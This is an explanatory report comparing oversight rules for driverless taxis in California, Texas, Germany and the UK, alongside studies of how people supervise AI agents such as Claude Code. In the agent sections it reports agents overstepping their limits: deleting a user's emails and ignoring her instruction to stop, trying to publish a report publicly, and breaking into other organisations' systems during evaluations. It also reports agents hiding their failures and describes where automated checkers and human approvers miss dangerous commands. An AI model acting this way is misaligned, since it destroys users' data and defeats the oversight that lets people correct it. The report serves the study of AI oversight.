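Of these powers, only the override works without the company's cooperation, and it requires someone to be at the car. Neighbours with a blocked drive can't use the emergency line. Thirty seconds is fast for a stalled car, but a car moving at 50 km/h travels more than 400 metres in that time. The new line was already compulsory when officers had to block the Waymo taxi on Interstate 280.

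California also regulates remote staff, who must be able to immobilise a car, bring it to a controlled stop and follow instructions from emergency crews. The adopted text published by the California DMV applies these requirements to commercial fleets as well as test cars. However, the rules, as the State Assembly describes them, don't require anyone to watch a car that hasn't sent a request for help.

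Remote staff need a driving licence, and the DMV has confirmed that a foreign one is acceptable. People who remotely drive heavy lorries may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour shift. Those who remotely drive other vehicles have no such limit, even though California requires taxi drivers to take a six-hour break after 12 hours of driving.

### How California enforces its rules

Until 2026, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's permit, and it did so sparingly. It can now also cut the number of cars, restrict where and when they run, or require a person on board. A regulator is probably more likely to act when it can impose a modest penalty. The DMV's November 2026 decision to keep Waymo off the freeways looks like a use of these narrower powers.

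Police officers can also issue a "notice of noncompliance" when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thought the car might hurt someone. But the State Assembly found no specified penalty for these notices. It also noted that the police don't have to send the DMV a copy and have no clear way to check that the company sent the notice.

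Companies must now report each time one of their cars gets stuck in a traffic lane, including how long it stood there, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether it stopped on railway tracks. Cities lacked similar information after the blackout. But a stop counts only if it ends with somebody retrieving the car or driving it away, in person or remotely, so a company might not have to report most stops like those in the blackout.

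The voice link requirement could also fail in court. Inside Global Tech notes that it regulates vehicle design, which federal law may reserve for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The telephone line and the geofencing orders concern how a company runs its service, so they seem less vulnerable to this challenge.

### Texas

Texas is introducing similar but less detailed rules. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that the rules will require licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of driverless fleets.

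The statute behind them, Senate Bill 2807 of 2025, requires a company to obtain state authorisation before it carries passengers or goods without a driver. The company has to certify that its cars can reach a safe state if the software fails. It must also give emergency crews a plan that explains how to contact its support staff while the cars are running and how to get a car off the road. The state can restrict, suspend or revoke the authorisation if the cars endanger the public. The statute sets no time limit for answering calls, such as California's 30 seconds, so a company could staff its line and still keep callers waiting.

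### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas. Each vehicle must have a *technical supervisor*, a person who can deactivate it at any time and approve manoeuvres for it. The supervisor normally works remotely and never steers.

Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the lane and the only way past is across a solid white line. The vehicle may not break the traffic rules on its own, so it enters a safe state, proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the data she needs to judge it. If she approves, the vehicle goes round the lorry. It must still not carry out a manoeuvre she has set if doing so would endanger anyone.

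The supervisor is therefore in the loop for unusual manoeuvres and can deactivate the autonomous system during the rest of the trip. If the supervisor deactivates it or the radio link breaks, the vehicle has to reach a safe state by itself, so its safety does not depend on a good connection, as it would with a remote stop button alone.

German law requires the vehicle to signal the need for a decision early enough for the supervisor to respond, but it doesn't specify a number of seconds. The supervisor must deactivate the vehicle without undue delay when it signals her to do so. When the vehicle has stopped in a safe state, she must promptly contact the passengers and take steps to protect other traffic. The Federal Motor Transport Authority grants the operating permit and can suspend or withdraw it.

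These duties mostly begin with a signal from the vehicle. The law lets one supervisor look after several vehicles and doesn't require her to watch any of them continuously. A vehicle that fails to recognise a closed road would give her no signal, and she would probably learn of the mistake from somebody else. But Germany's requirements for a supervisor's knowledge are stricter than California's. The 2022 implementing ordinance, as first issued, required a driving licence and a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree or a technician's certificate.

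### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

The British Parliament took almost the opposite approach in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Under the Act, a vehicle travels "autonomously" only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings to intervene immediately in the driving. To count as self-driving, it must be able to travel this way safely and legally, so a car that is safe only when somebody is watching it can't qualify.

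Where a vehicle has no one on board who could take over, a licensed operator must still oversee the journey and has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems, presumably including blocked streets and sick passengers. The Act leaves the operator's detailed duties, including any response times, to regulations. It allows companies to be fined and a vehicle type's authorisation to be suspended or withdrawn. Companies can commit a crime by withholding safety information or giving false safety information.

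Most of this is not yet in operation. In June 2025, the government announced that companies could run small pilots of taxi-like and bus-like services without a safety driver from spring 2026, and that it would implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. The pilots need permits under a separate scheme in the Act, and the authority that grants a permit must consult the emergency services likely to be affected. Ordinary trials follow a government code of practice that asks for a human on the loop, in the form of a safety operator, inside or outside the vehicle, who is ready to take control. The government wants finished vehicles to drive safely without such an operator.

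### The rules compared

| Rule | Who must be able to intervene | By what means | How fast | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (from December 2027) | People the deployer assigns | Override the output; intervene or stop the system in a safe state | No fixed time | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| GDPR, Article 22 | An employee of the organisation that decides | Contribute to the decision, or review it on request | Usually one month for a request | Up to €20 million or 4% of turnover |
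| California | Remote staff and emergency officials | Immobilise the car; telephone and voice link; override; order to clear an area | 30 seconds to answer; two minutes to direct the fleet | Limits on the fleet; loss of permit |
| Texas | Support staff, at the request of emergency crews | Contact and removal procedures in a response plan | No fixed time in the statute | Limits on the authorisation, or its loss |
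| Germany | Technical supervisor | Deactivate the vehicle; approve manoeuvres | Without undue delay | Loss of operating permit |
| UK (full Act planned for 2027) | Licensed operator | Detect problems and respond to them | Left to regulations | Fines; loss of authorisation |

All four sets of vehicle rules rely on software, not a person, to brake in the last few seconds before a collision. They give people the slower work of moving stuck cars, judging odd situations and keeping fleets away from emergencies. That division fits the evidence from Santa Monica and San Francisco. It also means that none of the four guarantees a passenger that someone is watching her taxi.

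### Whether the person can act

Critics object that a law can put a human into a process without ensuring the human can do anything useful. The policy scholar Ben Green has made this criticism of oversight policies in general. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, an expert named Walter complains that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is checking it. He adds that people sometimes judge a model's decisions poorly, partly because it is often unclear how the model reached them.

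The criticism applies most strongly to Article 22 of the GDPR, at least as it is worded. In guidelines adopted in 2018, European data protection authorities said that a company can't escape the article by adding a token human, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. This reading is sensible but hard to enforce, because an employee with full authority who agrees with the software 99 times out of 100 may be rubber-stamping its decisions, or the software may be right that often.

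Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. But as Baum and Laux admit, there is no agreed measure of "safe enough", and whether oversight is effective depends on the technology, the person and the setting together. For example, the article requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but knowing about the bias may not prevent it.

Baum and Laux also warn about giving one person both roles. Someone who must approve each decision is part of the process she is supposed to oversee, and may find it hard to judge that process from a distance. If a company can't avoid this, they suggest adding a second, independent group of people who look for patterns across many decisions. They also suggest showing the front-line worker where her judgement departs from an independent benchmark. In the Austin school bus case, a colleague who regularly rechecked a sample of agents' answers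 could not have stopped the taxi, but might have found out whether the error was common.

Regulators have mainly responded by promising more detail. The Omnibus regulation confirms that the European Commission will issue guidelines on applying the Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 14, and on the duties of deployers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a technical standard that covers human oversight. Good standards could define "effective" oversight in terms a company can test, such as the share of planted faults that overseers catch in a simulator and how long they take. If the standards only list documents to keep, a company could meet them even if its supervisor looks at her phone instead of watching the system.

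California's rules are narrower but easier to check. They set a time limit for answering calls and require a person who knows the situation and has specified powers. They don't guarantee that this person will make the right decision, but a fire department can check whether a company meets the time limit by calling the number at three in the morning and timing the answer.

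## Software agents: approving each step or watching and interrupting

An *AI agent* is a program that works towards a goal by planning a series of steps and carrying them out with other software. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code. While a chatbot answers a question about flights to Lisbon with text, an agent can search for flights, check your calendar, pay for a seat and email the itinerary to your colleagues. If it misreads the date, it buys you a ticket for the wrong day.

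Companies usually offer two ways to supervise an agent. The agent can ask permission before each consequential step, which puts the user in the loop for that step, or it can run while she watches and can interrupt, which puts her on the loop. If she goes to lunch, the first kind of agent waits for an answer the next time it needs permission, while the second keeps going with nobody to stop it.

*A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) lists four design choices for how an agent asks permission: when it must ask, who answers, what kind of answer it needs, and through which channel it asks. For example, a company might let an agent pay small invoices by itself but require it to text a manager for approval of large ones.

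### How supervision changes with experience

Most of the evidence comes from programmers. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the actions agents take through Anthropic's public API. Until August 2026, Claude Code, the company's own agent for programmers, asked the user for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file.

Anthropic analysed millions of interactions and found that people supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action about 20 per cent of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9 per cent of turns (the stretches of work between Claude starting and stopping), compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions.

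Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but a user who approves every step has less need to interrupt, because she can refuse. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent of interruptions), and another 17 per cent of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. These figures are evidence that people steer their agents, but not that they would catch a dangerous action.

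Watching also gets harder as agents work for longer. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Bainbridge thought people could pay attention to a machine for only half an hour when little is happening.

Claude Code also stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than users interrupt it. This helps only when the model detects its own uncertainty, and Waymo's taxis have the same limitation.

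Anthropic found that 73 per cent of nearly a million sampled actions by many companies' agents appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Claude classified the actions and sometimes detected a person where there was none, so the true figure is probably lower. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) warns that the phrase "human in the loop" can suggest safety even if nobody has shown that the person has any effect. Anthropic's figure counts people who were present, whether or not they affected what the agent did.

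### Prompts that nobody reads

When an agent asks permission dozens of times a day, people tend to stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls *approval fatigue*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts but rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude showed them. The high approval rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, since most commands are probably safe.

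Anthropic tested whether people read approval prompts. It hired 1,053 testers through a research firm and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automated checker, a separate program that reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands.

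The published figures are enough to work out how the two overlapped.

| | Checker blocked the command | Checker allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If either a tester or the checker could have stopped a command, 943 would have been stopped, only six more than by the checker alone. Letting a person overrule the checker might have made things much worse, because testers approved 800 of the commands it blocked, although they hadn't seen any warning from the checker.

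Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that interrupt less. Its testers were not risking their own code, so they may have been less careful than people at work. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss most of them. The checker missed 11 per cent, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

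People did better in Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. Those who decided on every action refused about 60 per cent of the unrequested ones. They saw only 18 prompts, and each described in plain language what the assistant would do and the amount, recipient or data involved. Some of the unrequested actions were fairly harmless, and most people were happy to let the assistant call the airport.

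Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and accessing private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. In the end they blocked only about 40 per cent. Yan recruited some of this group later, so the comparison isn't fully randomised. But people in every group reported high control, which suggests that feeling in control is a poor guide to how well protected someone is.

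Step-by-step approval can fail for reasons other than inattention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

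*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the action itself may not contain the information a person needs. Reading a customer list and emailing a supplier may each be fine, but if an agent reads the list and then emails the supplier, the supplier may now have the list.

People skip prompts partly because reading them takes a long time. If an agent makes 200 requests a day and each takes 30 seconds to understand, its user spends 100 minutes a day on them. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. One practitioner complained that clicking every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster". Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent skimmed them and 20.6 per cent approved by default. A third said they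 had become less careful over time.

Past approvals are an unreliable basis for deciding what to automate. Cheng and Cheng suggest that if people repeatedly approve similar actions, the agent may be able to take them safely without asking. But Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead.

Companies can also make their agents ask less often. An agent in a *sandbox*, a sealed-off area of the computer, can act freely there and ask only about actions outside it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that this cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84 per cent. Some agents ask for approval of a whole plan instead of each step. But *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that the only alternative to constant prompts in commercial agents is often an automated reviewer that users may have little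 or no control over.

Since 14 August 2026, Claude Code has used its automated checker by default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. This puts the user on the loop for most actions, provided she is watching. After the checker blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking her.

### Does overseeing agents weaken the overseer?

In a position paper of August 2026, Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents wears away the abilities that oversight requires. They treat approval fatigue as part of this larger problem.

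Software agents need supervision while they run because nobody can test them in advance on every sequence of actions they might take, and reviewing only their finished work misses some errors. But the supervisor faces more plans, commands and reasoning than she can read, and some of it may be misleading, since agents sometimes hide their failures. She is usually also trying to get her own work done.

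People then fall back on shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite interviews in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as the prompts mounted, which is good evidence that people take such shortcuts.

People's skills then fade over months as they delegate the hard parts of a job, as in Bainbridge's irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues point to research on deskilling and weaker critical thinking, and to early evidence of lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Much of this research is about people who used AI to do a task rather than people who oversaw an AI. Brain connectivity during essay writing is also weak evidence of whether an engineer can recognise a bad command.

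Users' loss of attention may also create a feedback loop, because developers often train and evaluate models on users' approval. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, and users will then scrutinise those summaries even less. Studies show that users prefer models that flatter them, but nobody has measured the whole loop in a working agent. The evidence is strong for a loss of attention within a session, weaker for a lasting loss of skill, and largely indirect for the feedback loop.

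Some of their remedies are for the companies that build agents, and others are for the organisations that use them. Developers could have users record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, group related actions so that users can judge them together, and leave simple checks to software. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff and have people regularly do the work without AI. They should also drop output targets that discourage scrutiny, and avoid choosing overseers who benefit when the agent's work is approved.

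Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them. An overseer who misses them could take a break or retrain. Bainbridge opposed artificial failures, but occasional planted errors may be worth some loss of trust. Without them, an employer can't easily tell whether someone overseeing a good agent is reviewing its work carefully or just approving everything. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike systems designed to make them rely on AI less.

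They answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. They also answer the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They accept that these would help, but argue that reading explanations takes the same attention that fatigue erodes, and that no interface can make up for a shift that is too long.

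The last objection is that better-trained agents will make oversight unnecessary. The reply is that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that training on ratings from inattentive people could make things worse.

A harder objection is that software may be better than people at approving actions. Mitchell and colleagues would use automated checks for matters that need no judgement, but Anthropic's checker had to judge whether a command was dangerous, and it did far better than the testers. Wilson and colleagues cite a review of over a hundred studies, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, particularly when the AI was the better one. People may therefore be more useful deciding what an agent should be allowed to do than approving each command.

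### Three months of oversight work

Most experiments on oversight last an hour or less, so they can't show what the work is like as a regular job. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months as they checked an AI learning assistant used by 159 statistics students. Each tutor read at least five anonymised conversations a week and commented on how the assistant should have behaved. The tutors read the conversations afterwards, so they could not have stopped a bad answer from reaching a student.

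The workload was manageable, but the tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether it made any difference. One said it was "like a chore". In week nine the researchers changed the interface so that tutors could filter conversations, save them for later, share them with each other, message students and receive comments on their own feedback. The researchers also revised the assistant's instructions once, using the tutors' earlier comments.

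The tutors liked choosing which conversations to read and sharing odd ones with colleagues, but they doubted that their feedback mattered. This is understandable, because the assistant changed only once in three months. They also contradicted one another, and sometimes themselves, about what counted as a fault. An interface can reveal such disagreements, but someone in charge has to decide how the assistant should behave.

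Several tutors said they learned from the task, which complicates the claim that oversight degrades the overseer. But Faas and colleagues note that a tutor who learns from the assistant may come to judge it by the assistant's own standards. The study was small and had no comparison group, and tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks. It measured how tutors experienced the work, so we don't know whether they caught more errors afterwards.

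### Emergencies and safeguards that buy time

For an agent's user, an emergency is usually an action that nobody can undo or an error that spreads faster than people can follow. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. A model may not follow a typed instruction, so a reliable stop has to cut off the agent's access without relying on the model.

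Anthropic reports that its checker stopped Claude from shutting down programs across about 2,000 parts of a computer cluster and destroying training work in progress. In another case, Claude tried to publish a report on a public website after an upload to an internal drive failed. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during evaluations, and both companies paused some training or testing.

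Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of the agent actions in its sample were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If an agent asked permission only for those, it would ask about once in every 125 actions, and its user would have time to read each request. But irreversible actions can be hard to recognise. Software that Yan tested for sorting an agent's tools by their consequences failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked.

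The time condition for human intervention applies to software agents too. If an agent deletes ten emails a second and its user takes 20 seconds to notice and stop it, it will have deleted 200. Reacting a few seconds faster would save a few dozen, but if the email program keeps deleted messages for 30 days, she can recover all of them.

| Safeguard | Example | What it does | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
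| Undo | Backups and earlier versions of files | Lets people reverse harm they notice late | Secrets that have already leaked; backups the agent can delete |
| Delay | Holding outgoing emails for ten minutes | Gives people time to cancel | Nobody looks, or the action is urgent |
| Spending limit | €100 a day | Caps the loss before anyone notices | Harm that costs the agent no money |
| Restricted permissions | Read-only access, or a sandbox | Prevents some actions altogether | Tasks that need wider access; mistakes in the settings |

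Practitioners already rely on some of these safeguards. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2 per cent were more willing to grant permission when the agent worked in an isolated environment, and 61.7 per cent would never give it access to sensitive data. One interviewee kept backups and preferred to delete files himself. Restrictions against leaks need to be in place beforehand, because a password can't be made secret again once a stranger has seen it. Anthropic's checker is designed never to approve sending secrets outside, so a user who wants to send them must leave the automatic mode or run the command herself.

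These safeguards also let people supervise at a more convenient time. The autonomous-vehicle company Nuro runs research agents overnight and has them return finished code by morning for engineers to review. Nobody needs to watch during the night, as long as the agents can't change anything important before an engineer has read their work.

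## Should systems that serve the public have a human on the loop?

A programmer can restore a deleted file from a backup, but nobody can give an ambulance back the forty minutes it lost behind a stalled taxi. Many people therefore think that any system serving the public should have someone watching who can step in. Their argument has five premises:

1. Such systems will meet situations their designers did not foresee.
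2. In some of those situations, a person would do better than the machine.
3. The organisation running the system can place a person where she is able to act in time.
4. The harm she prevents exceeds the harm from mistaken interventions, delay, misuse and cost.
5. People exposed to a risk they did not choose have a claim to some way of having it stopped.

If all five hold, every such system should have a human on the loop. The first four form a case based on consequences, and that case fails if intervention does more harm than good. The fifth is about fairness, so it could decide the question where the good and bad consequences are roughly equal.

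### Surprises, and who handles them better

Designers will almost certainly miss something. Crootof, Kaminski and Price explain in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that an algorithm's training data contains many examples of common situations and few of rare ones, and that faults in a complex program can combine in ways nobody expected. Careful testing doesn't remove the problem, as Airbus found with Qantas 72.

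In the San Francisco blackout, the stopped taxis were the problem. This weakens an argument opponents can make, that designers don't have to foresee every emergency if the machine has one response that suits nearly all of them, such as parking whenever its software is uncertain, whatever the cause. Smith describes the road conditions that day as unusual but "still foreseeable", so a company may be unprepared even for events it could have predicted.

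The claim that a person would sometimes do better than a machine is easiest to defend when she has information the machine lacks. Crootof and colleagues imagine software that estimates a treatment's risk on the assumption that the hospital can give a blood transfusion. A doctor who knows her patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses transfusions would correct the estimate. Similarly, a firefighter who has just closed a road has information about it that an approaching autonomous car lacks.

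Supporters of full autonomy point to how well machines have performed. In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) is puzzled that lawmakers want to require a human in the loop despite significant evidence that automation works well in healthcare, transport, finance and other high-stakes fields. If a machine outperforms people, an override may well replace a good decision with a worse one. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) reports that judges in several parts of the United States often overrode software that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and so detained more people. In experiments he reviews, people followed bad recommendations and rejected good ones.

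A machine can be better than a person on average and still be worse in some cases, so this record doesn't refute the premise. But if a person can't tell which cases those are, giving her an override may make the results worse overall. She has a good chance of telling if she has information the machine lacks, or if the failure is obvious, like an empty car stopped in a junction. She doesn't have to drive better than the software in either case. Someone who second-guesses a prediction using only the data the machine had has neither advantage.

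### Acting in time

A supervisor may have minutes to deal with a stalled taxi but too little time to intervene when a child runs into the road. Between these extremes, whether she can intervene effectively depends heavily on how her job is designed.

Green is pessimistic about human oversight. Organisations usually adopt a machine because it outperforms people, then ask the same people to check its work, and judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Chiodo and colleagues add that someone who can only say "proceed" or "halt" may lack the courage to halt, or doubt that she has the authority.

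American railway regulations are more encouraging. Crootof and colleagues describe the rules for systems that stop a train automatically to prevent an accident. Designers must keep the operator actively involved for at least 30 minutes at a time, warn her adequately before she has to act, and tell her what the automation is doing and why. The rules even specify where on the screen to put urgent information, and allow no more than seven colours. Companies must also record what they assume about human performance, so that they can compare those assumptions with experience. With such a comparison, Boeing might have learned sooner that pilots did not respond to MCAS as it had assumed.

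These rules are good evidence that a regulator can specify the human role in detail. They help in emergencies that leave a person time to read a warning and respond.

### Weighing the harm prevented against the cost

Michigan's unemployment agency provides a rough comparison of decisions with and without a person. Its software, called MIDAS, accused people of fraud and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that the accused often didn't check. If they didn't reply, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. According to Crootof and colleagues, a later audit found that 93 per cent of the fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44 per cent when a person had reviewed the case. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the reviewers, and an error rate of 44 per cent is still terrible. But the reviewers probably spared many people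 a false accusation.

When a system is rarely wrong, the cost of an overseer's mistaken stops can outweigh the mistakes she prevents. Suppose a system makes one harmful mistake in every 1,000 actions, each mistake costs €3,000, and an overseer catches 40 per cent of them. In 100,000 actions she prevents 40 mistakes and saves €120,000. If she also wrongly stops 1 per cent of the correct actions, at €100 each, those stops cost almost €100,000, which leaves about €20,000 to pay for her time. If she wrongly stops 2 per cent, the stops cost more than she saves.

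The temporary interventions that Herrmann proposes would make false alarms less disruptive. He also argues that intervention should be an exception, and that the organisation should reconfigure or replace a system if people routinely have to intervene in it.

Staff are another cost. Waymo would need about 12,600 people on 40-hour weeks to give each of its roughly 3,000 cars its own supervisor around the clock, whereas keeping 70 agents on duty takes about 300. If the extra wages made rides so expensive that passengers went back to human drivers who crash more often, the supervision could lead to more deaths.

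People can also misuse the power to intervene. The Germanwings co-pilot used legitimate controls to kill everyone on board. A hacker who gained access to a fleet's stop command could block streets across a city at once. The fourth premise is therefore most plausible when one person can protect many people with a few well-chosen interventions, and when the company can secure the controls she uses.

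### Risks that people did not choose

A cyclist riding beside a driverless taxi bears some of the risk and gets none of the savings. If the company alone decides when its cars should stop, it is judging a question in which it has a financial interest. This is the most persuasive reason to think the cyclist has a claim to some way to stop the car, even if she never uses it.

In decisions about individuals, the case for a human in the loop often rests on dignity. Crootof and colleagues report that some Europeans describe a human in the loop as a fundamental right, because a decision made only by software treats a person as an object. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky has called this view "neo-Luddite". The importance of dignity also depends on the system. Crootof and colleagues point out that dignity is not a reason to have a human decide whether to shoot down an incoming missile.

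One objection is that people impose risks on each other every day without giving each other a way to stop them. People on the ground, for example, can't halt an airliner overhead. Perhaps the cyclist is entitled only to a low risk and to compensation if she gets hurt. If an override made the taxi more dangerous, it would make no sense to add one for her sake.

But an ordinary taxi has a driver who can see the cyclist waving, and a police officer can order that driver to stop. Removing the driver removes both safeguards unless the company replaces them. The public has a good claim to a replacement under the fifth premise, but it doesn't have to be a person who watches every trip. An emergency line or a regulator who can suspend the fleet may be enough, if each works quickly enough to prevent the harm it is meant to prevent.

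### Does oversight excuse bad systems?

Green objects mainly that promising human oversight makes it easier to adopt systems that nobody should use. He surveyed 41 policies on government algorithms. Some restricted decisions made solely by software, others emphasised human discretion, and the most demanding called for "meaningful" human oversight. He found little evidence that people could do the job any of these policies gave them. The policies nevertheless reassured the public and shifted responsibility from the officials who bought the software to the employees who used it.

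Detroit police arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The companies behind the system also blamed the people who used it. Green thinks no overseer could make that system acceptable.

Green's evidence mostly concerns judges, police officers and caseworkers who must decide how far to trust a prediction about someone. Overseeing a driverless taxi is often easier, because anyone can see that a car blocking a fire engine is in the wrong place. Even for caseworkers, the evidence is mixed. Green cites a study of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

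He proposes *institutional oversight* rather than removing people and letting algorithms run by themselves. An agency would first have to justify in writing its use of an algorithm and present evidence that people can oversee it. The public would then have a chance to review the case, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm without approval. The evidence would come from experiments, first with ordinary people and then with the staff who will do the job. After introducing the system, the agency would keep monitoring how staff use it.

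A city could ask the same of a taxi company. To get a permit, the company would have to show in trials that its own staff notice a planted fault and deal with it in time. This would put the burden of proof on whoever claims that a human on the loop makes the service safe.

Part of Green's objection holds even if the overseer is excellent. Accurate, well-supervised facial recognition may still expand surveillance that a community doesn't want, and the power to correct a system's mistakes does not give anyone a say in whether the city should use it.

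### The moral crumple zone

An overseer may also be there to take the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the overseer to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. After an accident with a complex automated system, people may hold the overseer responsible even though she had little control over what happened. EPIC quotes Elish as saying that this protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

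After the collision of the *John S. McCain*, the US Navy charged the ship's captain with homicide. Crootof and colleagues cite reporting that nobody responsible for the confusing steering system had faced any known consequences. Arizona prosecutors decided not to charge Uber over the death of Elaine Herzberg, but they charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

The Arizona case fits Elish's description only partly, because the operator had working controls and bore some responsibility for not watching the road. But blaming only her would give a company little reason to change a job in which inattention is likely.

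Elish's argument is a reason to match overseers' responsibility to their power, not to take away their power to intervene. A law could make the company liable for harm its system causes, even when an overseer made a mistake, and punish the overseer only for serious misconduct. Overseers might also be more willing to intervene if they knew that a reasonable mistake would not end their careers.

### What the person is there to do

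When a person and a machine work together, each changes how the other works. Policymakers often overlook this and add a person because they think people are good at whatever the machine does badly. Crootof and colleagues call this the MABA-MABA trap, after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", which treat the two as separate parts. A badly designed combination can be the worst of both, because the person slows down the algorithm and the algorithm's speed leaves the person no time to think.

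They identify nine reasons for putting a person in the loop, a phrase they use broadly for anyone involved in a particular algorithmic decision.

| Role | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, bias or unsuitable results | An officer checks a facial recognition match |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | A pilot takes over from a faulty autopilot |
| Justificatory | Give reasons | An official explains a refusal of parole |
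| Dignitary | Show respect for the person affected | A judge passes sentence |
| Accountability | Answer for the outcome | A doctor remains liable for a diagnosis |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something | An employee signs off without changing anything |
| Friction | Slow the system down | A trader approves each high-speed trade |
| Warm body | Preserve a job | A driver stays in an automated lorry |
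| Interface | Help people use the system | A clerk enters a customer's details |

These roles require different powers. Somebody who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Somebody who explains a decision only has to understand it, and somebody who is there only to absorb blame needs no power.

In an emergency, the public mostly needs the system to keep working and its mistakes to be corrected, but companies and unions may want a person involved for other reasons. The Social Science Research Council describes human-in-the-loop laws as a hard-won protection for workers facing automation, and cites a 2026 Washington state law that requires physicians to review certain algorithmic decisions. Protecting jobs is a legitimate aim, but a law written for that purpose may do little to improve safety.

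Crootof and colleagues want regulators to say what the human in the loop is for, or make companies say it, and then regulate the whole system. Under this approach, a company that claimed its lorry driver was there for emergencies would have to give her the training, warnings and controls to handle one. Crootof and colleagues take no side on whether people or algorithms should make a given decision.

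### A gate or a switch?

Even if a system needs a person, it may be better to have her approve each action than to have her watch and interrupt. A simple model compares the gate (approval) with the switch (interruption). Let *e* be the share of the system's actions that are errors, and *L* the average loss from an error. An approver catches a share *g* of the errors, and a watcher catches a share *s*. Waiting for approval costs *d* per action. The expected cost per action is then:

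gate: e·L·(1 − g) + d

switch: e·L·(1 − s)

The switch is better when its cost is lower, which simplifies to:

e·L·(g − s) < d

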